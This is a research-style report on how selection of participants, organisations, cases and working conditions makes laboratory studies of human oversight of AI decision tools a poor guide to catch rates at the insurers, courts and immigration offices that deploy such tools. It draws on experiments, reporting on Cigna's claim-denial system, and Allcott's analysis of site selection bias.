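# Selection effects in who deploys AI decision tools, and what they do to studies of human oversight

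## The question: who is studied and who deploys

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks software's recommendations before they take effect. Hospitals, insurers, courts and immigration offices use software to help decide individual cases, and lawmakers often require that someone be able to overrule it. Researchers have run many experiments to find out how often people notice when such software is wrong. Many of the participants are paid volunteers with no stake in the software, whereas people who check it at work often have an employer who bought it to save time or money. Researchers don't yet know how well the experimental results apply to those workplaces.

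In one such experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people £1.95 each to check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where researchers find people for online tasks. Each table came with a figure, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table, and their answers had no consequences for them, except that half were offered a 75p bonus for being in the most accurate tenth.

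At the American health insurer Cigna, company doctors checked the output of a system called PXDX. The system compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and flags claims that do not match. According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

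The volunteers and the doctors differ in their training, what they look at, and how much time they have. The Cigna records give the seconds spent per case but do not count wrong denials, so they do not show how much the doctors missed. Readers also cannot work that out from the volunteers' results without knowing which of those differences matter.

### Terms

A *decision tool* is software that scores, flags or makes recommendations about individual cases. The *deployer* is the organisation that adopts the tool and sets the conditions under which people work with it. The *overseer* is the person who reviews the output and can overrule it. An *override* is any decision against the tool's recommendation, whether right or wrong. An *oversight study* measures how well people detect and correct a tool's errors. These studies often use *neutral volunteers*, who neither chose the tool nor gain from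 the time it saves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it.

The *catch rate* is the share of the tool's errors that the overseer corrects, and the *residual error* is the share of all cases still wrong after review. Suppose a tool makes recommendations on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer who corrects 60 of the 100 has a catch rate of 60%. If she also overrides 18 of the 900 correct recommendations, 40 + 18 = 58 claims end up wrong, a residual error of 5.8%. In general,

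residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)v

where e is the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and v the share of correct recommendations that the overseer wrongly overrides.

If the same overseer gets a better tool, one that errs in only 20 claims out of 1,000, she leaves 8 errors standing and adds about 20 of her own. That makes about 28 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody reviewed the claims. So a high catch rate doesn't prove that review helps. In the emissions experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and also rejected more correct figures, and on balance they were more accurate. But the researchers scored them on seven figures, four of which were wrong. Scepticism improves accuracy at that error rate, but it may not with a tool that is nearly always right.

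### Three things that can change

A catch rate can be written as c(o, k, w) because it depends on the overseer o, the case k (the file and the tool's output for it) and the working conditions w, such as the time allowed and the effort an override takes. All three mattered even within the single experiment by Beck and colleagues. People who favoured AI let more errors through. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, but 31% of those they could recognise as wrong only by understanding the rules of the task. They also made somewhat fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value after rejecting a wrong one.

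Methodologists describe this as a problem of *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds for people, cases and conditions outside the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

Now let o, k and w stand for the study and o′, k′ and w′ for the deployment. The gap between them is c(o′, k′, w′) − c(o, k, w), and switching one element at a time divides it into steps:

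- change the overseer: c(o′, k, w) − c(o, k, w)
- change the case: c(o′, k′, w) − c(o′, k, w)
- change the conditions: c(o′, k′, w′) − c(o′, k′, w)

When one adds these up, the intermediate terms cancel and exactly the gap remains. The size of each step, however, depends on the order of switching. Some invented catch rates, with the cases held fixed, show why:

| | One minute per case | Two seconds per case |
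|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 60% | 10% |
| Specialist | 80% | 12% |

A specialist with two seconds scores 48 points lower than a volunteer with a minute. If we change the expertise first, it adds 20 points, and the loss of time then subtracts 68. If we change the time first, its loss subtracts 50 points, and expertise then adds only 2, because a specialist with two seconds has hardly any chance to use it.

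The three elements can be changed in six possible orders. Averaging over all of them gives a definite split, which economists call a Shapley decomposition, but the average is a convention and does not predict the effect of any actual change. The share of the gap due to the people has a single value only where people and conditions do not interact, which seems unlikely in this field. An experiment that varies one element measures a single step, with the other elements fixed at the settings chosen for the experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does this by comparing American military cadets with the general public on the same aircraft-recognition task.

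### Four points of selection

A series of choices determines which overseers and cases end up in a study or a deployment. If those choices are related to how well oversight works, they create a selection effect, which can enter at four points.

People and sites have to agree to be studied. Of the 3,187 people whom Beck and colleagues first invited to check emissions tables, 39% did so, and the researchers filled the remaining places with other Prolific users. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another Prolific experiment on AI advice, participants volunteered 40 to 45 minutes for $6 and a possible $6 bonus, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers British pilots of two AI tools, one to summarise asylum interviews and one to search policy documents. Neither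 tool gives scores or recommendations, so they are decision tools only in a loose sense. The department picked the participating units by their availability and warned that they were not representative.

Organisations decide whether to adopt AI decision tools. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. An insurer with many small claims therefore has more to gain from a tool like PXDX than one with few, and the gain comes from not having a doctor read the file.

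Within an organisation, some staff use the tool and others avoid it. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a real deployment in which reviewers often either used the system willingly or became very critical whenever it made a mistake, and the critics might stop using it altogether. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector and found that the choice depended partly on a person's background and view of the AI. If sceptics at work also catch more errors, as they did among the volunteers, then when sceptics stop using a tool, the people left overseeing it are those least likely to correct it.

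Someone also chooses the cases. Cigna sent only some claims through PXDX. The list concentrated on tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars, and the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. In the asylum pilot, technical specialists read every summary beforehand and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. That was a sensible precaution with real asylum claims, but it meant the pilot could not measure how many of those errors caseworkers would have caught.

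### What the deployer does next

The account so far leaves out how the job changes once the tool is in place. A deployer can keep the same staff and cases and still change the catch rate, by cutting review time or by making it more trouble to override the tool than to accept its output. In the notation above, selection affects o and k, and the deployer's later decisions affect w.

The Home Office's IPIC tool, which recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action, shows a change of that second kind. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The department told the British data protection regulator, the ICO, that a member of staff considers each recommendation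 and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The two accounts are compatible, because rejecting takes more work even without a target, and extra work of this sort reduced corrections among the volunteers. Neither account gives the share of wrong recommendations that officials accept.

The two causes, selection of organisations and cuts in review time, can each occur without the other. If a regulator assigned a decision tool to insurers by lottery, the insurers with the tool would resemble the others on average, so there would be no selection of organisations. Any of them could still halve its review time the following week. If insurers instead chose whether to adopt the tool, but the law fixed a minimum review time per case, selection would remain but the law would prevent the cut.

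Either cause can leave adopters with a low catch rate, so the two look alike in ordinary data. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a mathematical model of academic peer review, offers a parallel. In the model, as AI gets better at writing reviews, less conscientious people who used to decline invitations start accepting them and letting the AI do the work. The pool of reviewers grows and average effort falls. An editor who saw only the average might conclude that the original reviewers were putting in less effort.

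The remedy for the gap depends on its cause. If the cause is selection, a researcher can recruit overseers from the organisations that adopt the tools. If the cause is changed conditions, this recruitment helps only when the study also reproduces the workload, though a regulator could limit the workload directly. Both causes may come from the same motive, because a deployer that bought a tool to save time also has a reason to shorten the review.

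### What rests on the answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". This requirement applies to deployed systems, and much of the evidence on whether people can meet it comes from studies.

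A current case is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six American states in January 2026. Private companies, which may use AI, decide whether patients get advance approval for certain procedures, and a human clinician must review every denial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They also forfeit their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low quality scores reduce their pay, so not all of their incentives favour denial. In letters from the first three months, officials questioned one company's pattern of denials, but the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. An experiment on neutral volunteers would be weak evidence about clinicians who review denials for companies with these incentives.

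Engineers also rely on human reviewers in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that evaluates tenders. The AI and the human reviewer were inconsistent in 2.8% of evaluations, below the preset limit of 5%. The paper concludes that the organisation can safely adopt the AI alongside or partly in place of the existing human review, and expects this to reduce reviewers' work. But that reduction would change the reviewers' working conditions, so the 2.8% rate may not hold after adoption. The paper recommends continuous monitoring of agreement, but agreement would also be high if the reviewers had stopped checking.

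The assumed success rate of human review can decide a study's result. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a method for deciding which cases an AI agent may handle alone and which go to a person, and assumes that human review succeeds 90% of the time. Lowering that figure to 80%, with the same agents, raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that let the agent handle anything alone could exceed a reliability of 0.775, and 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers also listed weak assumptions about the efficacy of human oversight as one of the gaps in the Google DeepMind safety case.

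### Evidence in parts

Few studies test the whole question directly. That would require researchers to plant or identify errors in the same tool's output at organisations that had and had not adopted it, and to record how much time each gave its staff to check the output. The evidence therefore has to be pieced together from studies of parts of the question, and it is thinnest for tools in real use. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 9 of 87 studies used real alert data or an operational deployment.

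Field trials do not remove the difficulty either. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that a judge who sees a tool's score in only some cases may treat it differently from one who sees it in all of them, so a partial trial can misjudge a full roll-out. Pilot results can also still be used as evidence long after the pilot ends. When a member of parliament asked about the asylum tools' error rates, the minister's reply (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*) gave the 9% figure from the 2024 pilot. By then, the policy search tool had been in full use for nine months, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026).

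Human oversight is not necessarily worse in deployment than in studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers thirteen studies that looked for automation bias. Nine found it, five of them with online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Thirteen studies are too few to settle much, but they suggest that some professionals check a tool more carefully than the volunteers who stand in for them.

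## What laboratory oversight experiments measure

To measure a catch rate, researchers need cases with known answers, a tool that gets some of them wrong, and people to review its output. Workplaces rarely offer all of these, so most researchers create these conditions themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or online workers. The experiments averaged about 309 participants.

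### The steps of an experiment

Researchers usually recruit participants through the websites Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read instructions, often take a short comprehension test, and then work through a series of cases, each with the tool's recommendation. In 7 of the 22 experiments, the researchers simulated the AI, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures.

Researchers choose how often a simulated tool errs, and they have a practical reason to set the rate high. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a participant who checks 25 recommendations will see half an error on average, and 200 participants will see about 100 errors in total. At an error rate of 50%, they would see about 2,500. But people who keep seeing errors may look harder for the next one. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this concern by making the first three figures either all right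 or all wrong, and it made no real difference to how participants handled the other seven. However, ten tables are too few to show how months of mostly correct output affect a reviewer.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the tool's, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed their minds. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, received claims that the system had already flagged. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people rely on a recommendation more when they see it before forming their own view. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore overstate the catch rate in workplaces where the tool's output comes first.

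Finally, the researchers choose an outcome measure. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, which is 100% minus the catch rate. Nine reported "relative self-reliance", which counts only the cases where the participant's first answer was right and the tool's was wrong. For the same behaviour, relative self-reliance can be much higher than the catch rate. Suppose a tool gives wrong yes-or-no advice in 100 cases. A participant's own first answer is right in 60 of them, and she sticks to it in 45, so her relative self-reliance is 45/60, or 75%. In the other 40 cases she had already made the same mistake as the tool, so its advice gave her no reason to think again. She has caught 45 of the 100 errors, which makes her catch rate 45% and her over-reliance 55%.

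### Green and Chen's bail experiments

American judges deciding on bail often see a risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) is an early study of what people do with such a score.

Green and Chen started from US Department of Justice records and kept the 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, because the outcome of release was known only for them. Of these, 29.8% had missed court or been rearrested. Green and Chen trained a model on five facts about each person: age, type of offence, and the numbers of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. When comparing a random defendant who missed court or was rearrested with a random one who did neither, the model gives the first a higher score about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tools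 that courts use perform about as well as this model.

In June 2018, 601 Mechanical Turk workers completed the task, and Green and Chen kept the data of the 554 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each worker read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a pool of 500, and estimated each one's risk in steps of ten percentage points. A random part of the group also saw the model's score. Because both groups judged the same 500 people, Green and Chen could calculate the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

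influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here r is the model's score, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. If the score puts a defendant's risk at 60%, people who don't see it estimate 40%, and people who see it estimate 50%, the influence is 0.5.

Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the model's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy. When the score pointed towards a higher risk, it influenced participants 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was black.

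In this experiment, Green and Chen measured whether, over many cases, people add to the tool's accuracy or take away from it, which is closer to residual error. The experiment does not yield a catch rate, because a reviewer has no error to catch in a single case. If the model puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 30% and he then misses court, the model has not made an error, since about three in ten such defendants are expected to.

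Their payment scheme shows how hard it is to reward care. Each worker received $2, plus up to 8 cents per prediction according to the formula

payment = 8 cents × (1 − (p − y)²)

where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Under this formula people earn most, on average, by giving their honest estimate. It does little to reward reading the profiles, however. Someone who answered 50% for all 25 defendants would have earned a bonus of exactly $1.50, and the average participant earned $1.54. Answering 30% every time would have brought in about $1.58, if the 500 defendants resembled the full set. The median participant finished everything, including the tutorial and two surveys, in 12 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute per defendant.

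Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, again recruited on Mechanical Turk and added decisions about loans. Lurie and Mulligan (2020), in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, object to this whole line of work because online workers lack a judge's training, professional identity and place in an organisation. Lurie and Mulligan also question the outcome measure, because a judge may depart from a score on purpose, for instance to be lenient with the young, and researchers who measure only the accuracy of predictions count this as a mistake.

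Recruiting real judges would not fully answer Lurie and Mulligan's objection. They cite a 1975 study in which judges weighed a defendant's criminal record when they read written cases, but in court almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation. In the notation of the previous section, such an experiment has the right overseer o but the wrong conditions w. Green and Chen had warned that their participants were not judges, and they offered their findings as behaviours to look for before courts rely on such tools. The objection does not undermine that use, but it does rule out treating the 25.9% as a forecast for a courtroom.

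### Recruiters and the quality of the tool

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether people check a good tool less carefully than a mediocre one. He first set out the reasoning in a small mathematical model, then ran an experiment with professionals doing something close to their usual job.

Suppose a tool's output leaves a recruiter believing that a candidate is good with probability P. She can decide on that basis, and she will be right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Or she can study the application at a cost C, which the model measures on the same scale as the value of a right decision. The model assumes that studying it always gives the right answer. She will do so only when

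C < P < 1 − C

With C = 0.1, the recruiter checks a case when the tool leaves her between 10% and 90% sure, and otherwise accepts up to a 10% risk of error. A more precise tool pushes more cases outside that band, so she checks fewer of them. She and the tool together can then make more mistakes than she would with a useless tool, because she would check every case if the tool were useless. The mistakes disappear again as the tool approaches perfection. An employer that cuts review time or requires a written reason for each override raises the cost C, which widens the range of cases that go unchecked.

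Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on a freelancing website through an advertisement that read like one for ordinary work. He paid their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's actual score. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no tool or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told those with a tool how accurate it was. Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications and received feedback on them.

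Recruiters without a tool spent about 20 seconds on an application. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% tool spent no longer than those without one. Recruiters followed the weaker tool in roughly 53% of cases and the better one in 74%. The number of sections they opened in each application hardly differed, so the extra effort showed up only in the time they spent.

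It is less clear whether the extra time produced better decisions. The group with the weaker tool did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. That group made the right decision about 75% of the time and the other group about 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The better tool was right in 85% of cases on its own, about 11 points more often than the recruiters who reviewed its output, so they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker tool were roughly as accurate as the tool itself, and those with the nearly perfect tool were right only about 85% of the time. People did relax when the tool was good, as the model predicts, but they lost more accuracy by overriding it when it was right.

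The gain from the weaker tool came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its recommendations. With the nearly perfect tool, the same willingness made them less accurate than the beginners. An expert reviewer can therefore look better or worse than a novice, depending on the error rate the experimenter chose.

### Managers in organisations that list AI as staff

None of these experiments compares people from organisations that have adopted AI with people from organisations that have not. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these managers, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents (here, software that takes on tasks or a role) on its organisational or workflow charts.

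About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents with planted errors. Everyone had 20 minutes for all five. Finance managers received budget reports, and the others received job descriptions. All managers in a field received the same documents, and only the description of the author varied. A third of the managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis covers 813 managers.

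Across the whole group, the label made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. A difference appeared when Wiles and colleagues looked separately at managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the chart. In that group, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the review score by 16%. That score, known as F1, combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. The first of these is the catch rate, and it fell by about 7 points. The approximate catch rates for the two AI labels are:

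| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents on the chart | 37% | 30% |
| No AI agents on the chart | 42% | 44% |

The two groups of managers differ by 5 points with the tool label, which is not statistically significant, and by about 14 with the employee label. The table shows, with real data, the problem illustrated by the invented table in the previous section. The drop from the bottom left to the top right is 12 points. Changing the managers first accounts for 5 of those points, and changing the label accounts for the other 7. Changing the label first adds 2 points, and changing the managers then subtracts 14. A study that tested only ordinary managers would have made the label look harmless.

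When an "AI employee" had written the documents, the managers in the top row also held themselves about 9 percentage points less responsible for them, and held the AI more responsible. They asked for a second reviewer in about 72% of cases instead of 50%. They were missing so many errors that this was often the right decision, and an organisation that provides the second reviewer might lose little. They were not aware of being lax in general. In the first survey, 66% of managers with AI on the chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, against 59% of the others.

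The results call for caution because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but not the employers. Organisations with AI on the chart were larger, and their managers were more junior and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI did not explain the pattern, but something else might. The key group is also small, probably about 60 managers per label. Even in the bottom row, 77% of managers used generative AI at least weekly. The study compares organisations that have given AI a formal role with those that have not, and does not involve a decision tool that either kind bought to save time.

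### How neutral the volunteers are

Online workers did not choose the tool, but many gain from the time it saves, so they are only partly neutral. A worker paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by finishing sooner. Beck and colleagues paid £1.95 for about nine minutes of checking plus the instructions, so a minute saved was worth somewhat less than 20p to a worker with another task waiting. The 75p bonus for the most accurate tenth was worth 7.5p on average, so on these numbers such a worker could expect to earn more by hurrying.

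It is less certain that participants hurried. The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already trying their best and the task was hard. Many spent longer on the tables than the researchers had expected, and some wrote in to say they cared about the work.

Other researchers seldom examine the question. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, eight did not describe payment, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Most of the researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose. Few varied the pay. One team that did found that rewards changed how far people over-relied on the AI, while another found that the size of the stake made no difference to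 lay people's trust in a model. The two studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so both may be right.

The study of managers by Wiles and colleagues shows more clearly how incentives can decide a result. When asking for a second reviewer carried no penalty, about 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for one. When an unnecessary request could lose them tickets in the experiment's reward scheme, 45% did. An experimenter could therefore report that nearly all of the same people are cautious, or fewer than half, depending on who bears the burden of a second review, which in a workplace is the deployer's decision.

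Volunteers may also like AI more than the general public does. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants had already reported their attitudes to AI in a survey designed to be representative of American adults. The rest were ordinary Prolific users, who accepted wrong figures about as often as the survey participants who liked AI most. If people in adopting organisations also tend to like AI, as the managers in the org-chart study did, the usual online sample may resemble them more than a representative sample would.

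Laboratory experiments can therefore err in both directions. They may understate the care people take at work, because participants have little at stake and often know little about the subject. The explainable-AI survey suggests this, as the report's earlier contrast between online workers and experts showed. Two of the studies that found automation bias used experts, but on tasks that didn't match their jobs. A few others gave experts their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The exact split is uncertain, because the survey counts nine studies that found automation bias but sorts them into groups that add up to ten.

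Those studies also differ in their tasks, not only in their participants' expertise. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, such as whether an offender would reoffend, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Only 12 of the 41 entries in the survey's overview tested the specialists the system was meant for. With so few specialists tested and tasks that differ in difficulty, it is hard to tell whether novices trust AI too much or everyone does when the task is hard.

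Laboratory experiments may also overstate how careful people are at work. Experimenters remove participants who aren't paying attention, as Green and Chen did with 47 of their 601, whereas an employer may not notice such people. Participants know their answers will be scored. They encounter errors often, usually have time to check, and stop after about a quarter of an hour. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, had a monthly scorecard for speed, and the reporting on them mentions none for wrong denials. Which set of influences is stronger will vary between deployments, so no standard correction can convert a laboratory catch rate into a workplace one.

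### Why researchers still use laboratories

The main defence of these experiments is that field data often cannot be used to compute a catch rate, because nobody in the workplace knows which recommendations were wrong. Dell'Acqua could score his recruiters only because he had the applicants' test results. A company hiring real candidates never learns how the ones it rejected would have done, and a court does not learn whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial.

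Laboratory experiments can also isolate causes. Organisations choose which AI they adopt and how they describe it to their staff. If reviewers at firms that call their AI an "employee" miss more errors, the cause may be the label, or the firm may have hired people who trust AI or given reviewers less time. Wiles and colleagues assigned the label at random, so they could separate its effect from those of other differences. Researchers can similarly vary time pressure while holding everything else fixed.

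Laboratory results are better evidence of what affects oversight than of how often people catch errors outside the laboratory. The finding that people correct less when correcting takes more work has a fair chance of holding in an immigration office, and Beck and colleagues note that survey researchers had seen the same effect long before. The share of participants who caught the hardest errors in the emissions tables, 31%, depends on those tables, those people and that payment. Even a causal finding may not hold elsewhere, since the effect of the "AI employee" label appeared in one group of managers and not in the other.

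In an experiment, researchers can also show people a wrong recommendation to see whether anyone objects, which the Home Office could not ethically do with real asylum claims.

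## Who agrees to be studied

Someone has to agree to an oversight study before it can take place, whether online or in a hospital. Volunteers can decline an invitation, and an insurer can refuse to let researchers count its reviewers' mistakes. If the people and organisations that agree would catch more or fewer errors than those that refuse, the study's catch rate will be wrong for those that refuse. Recruiting more volunteers of the same sort will not correct it.

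No study seems to have measured this error directly for human oversight. The best evidence on how large it can get comes from studies of letters about electricity use and trials of AI coding tools. Neither measures whether people catch a tool's mistakes, but both show how selection into a study works and how hard it is to correct for afterwards.

### When a result carries over

In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) asks when a researcher can use the effect of a programme in one population to predict its effect in another. Each individual has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the programme and Y(0) without it, and the effect is the difference, τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

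The model fits oversight if each "individual" is one wrong recommendation by a decision tool and the programme is human review. Y is 1 if the final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without review, the wrong recommendation takes effect, so Y(0) = 0. With review, Y(1) is 1 if the overseer corrects the recommendation and 0 if not. The average of τ over all the tool's errors is therefore the catch rate.

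Let D be 1 for errors in the study and 0 for errors in the deployment that the researcher wants to know about. X stands for everything the researcher has recorded about an error and its review, such as the type of error, the overseer's experience and the time available. Besides the usual requirements for a fair comparison within the study, Allcott needs two conditions:

- external unconfoundedness: D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X
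- external overlap: 0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". External unconfoundedness means that if an error in the study and an error in the deployment look alike on everything the researcher recorded, an overseer is equally likely to catch either. External overlap means that each combination of recorded features has some chance of being in the study and some chance of being outside it. To predict a deployment, the researcher needs every combination found there to appear in the study too.

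If both conditions hold, the researcher can calculate the effect in the deployment from the study's data:

E[τ | D = 0] = E[ E[Y | T = 1, D = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, D = 1, X] | D = 0 ]

Here T is 1 for individuals who received the programme and 0 for those who did not. The inner difference is the effect in the study at given values of X, and the outer average weights it by how common those values are in the deployment. For catch rates the T = 0 term is zero, which leaves

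catch rate in deployment = Σ (share of the deployment's errors with features x) × (study's catch rate for features x)

where the sum runs over all values of x. Imagine an office where a fifth of the tool's errors are spelling mistakes and the rest require knowledge of the rules. With the catch rates from the emissions experiment, 82% and 31%, the formula predicts 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 41%.

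That prediction fails if something unrecorded, such as diligence, affects both who takes part and who catches errors. If the minority who accepted Beck and colleagues' first invitation were more diligent than the others, weighting the results by age or education would not remove the difference. At work, the managers most willing to let researchers plant errors may be those who already audit their reviewers. Either pattern would violate external unconfoundedness.

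External overlap fails when a deployment includes circumstances that no study reproduces. A study in which nobody works as fast as Cigna's doctors has no results at that speed to give more weight to. The two conditions are also in tension, because recording more detail about each review makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but less likely that the study contains another review like it.

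Because employers usually decide whether their staff take part, Allcott also states the problem for *sites*. A site is a place where the programme could run, together with its population, its version of the programme and its economic surroundings. A researcher who studies one hospital and makes predictions about another has to assume that the effect is the same in both once X is the same, which is rarely plausible. With many hospitals the differences may average out, and a weaker assumption is enough:

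E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

Here τₛ(x) is the average effect at site s for individuals with features x, and Dₛ is 1 if the site is in the study. The assumption holds if researchers draw many sites at random. It may fail when sites volunteer, and Allcott calls the resulting error *site selection bias*.

### A test with 111 trials

To test for this bias, a researcher needs trials of the same programme at many sites, including sites that joined late. Allcott found them at Opower, a company that sent letters to households on behalf of electricity companies. Each letter compared the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. Opower normally withheld the letters from a random control group, so the effect at each site was easy to measure. By February 2013 the company had started 111 such trials at 58 electricity companies,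 covering 8.6 million households.

Allcott used detailed records of about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect of the letters at the next 101. At the first ten, the letters had reduced electricity use by 1.7%. He adjusted for recorded differences between the households, such as house size and electric heating. A linear model predicted a saving of about 1.9%, and reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones gave about 1.7%. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about half and a third of the true effect. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

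The adjustments did not help. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and they made up 36% of homes at the later sites, compared with 12% at the early ones. The linear model therefore raised its prediction for the later sites when it should have lowered it. Across the 101 later sites, the predicted effects were not correlated with the actual ones.

This was a favourable case for prediction because the treatment was a standard letter that hardly varied between sites, the samples were huge, and there were ten replications in different parts of the country. In an oversight study, the tools, cases and staff would also differ between sites, and there would usually be only a few hundred participants.

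### Why the early sites did better

Some of the selection was deliberate. Electricity companies often sent the letters to heavy users first because they had more electricity to save. When a company later extended the programme to another group of customers, the effect was on average 0.091 percentage points smaller than in the previous group. Much of that decline disappeared once Allcott controlled for the households' electricity use.

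Other differences arose without anyone aiming for a good result. Companies in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until other companies had shown that the letters worked or until regulators demanded more conservation. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less attentive to what the company sent them. Opower's co-founder told Allcott that in the early days neither his company nor its clients knew where the letters would work best. The founders had approached 50 to 100 electricity companies and started with the ten that agreed.

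Allcott could measure some characteristics of the electricity companies, and these explained just under a third of the decline between early and late sites. He concludes that even the results of all 111 trials might not give an unbiased forecast for the country.

Selection can bias results in either direction. By 2013, investor-owned companies were over-represented among Opower's clients, which on its own would make the measured savings too small for the country as a whole. But the clients' customers were also richer and more environmentalist, which had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Allcott also points out that organisations willing to test a new programme may already run several good ones, in which case another would add less there than elsewhere.

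Something similar could happen with oversight. A careful organisation may remove a tool's obvious mistakes before its reviewers see them, as the Home Office did in its asylum pilot. The reviewers are then left with the subtle errors and will catch a smaller share of them, although few errors get through overall. If such organisations were also the most willing to be studied, published catch rates would underestimate those at other organisations.

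### Hospitals and unwilling sites

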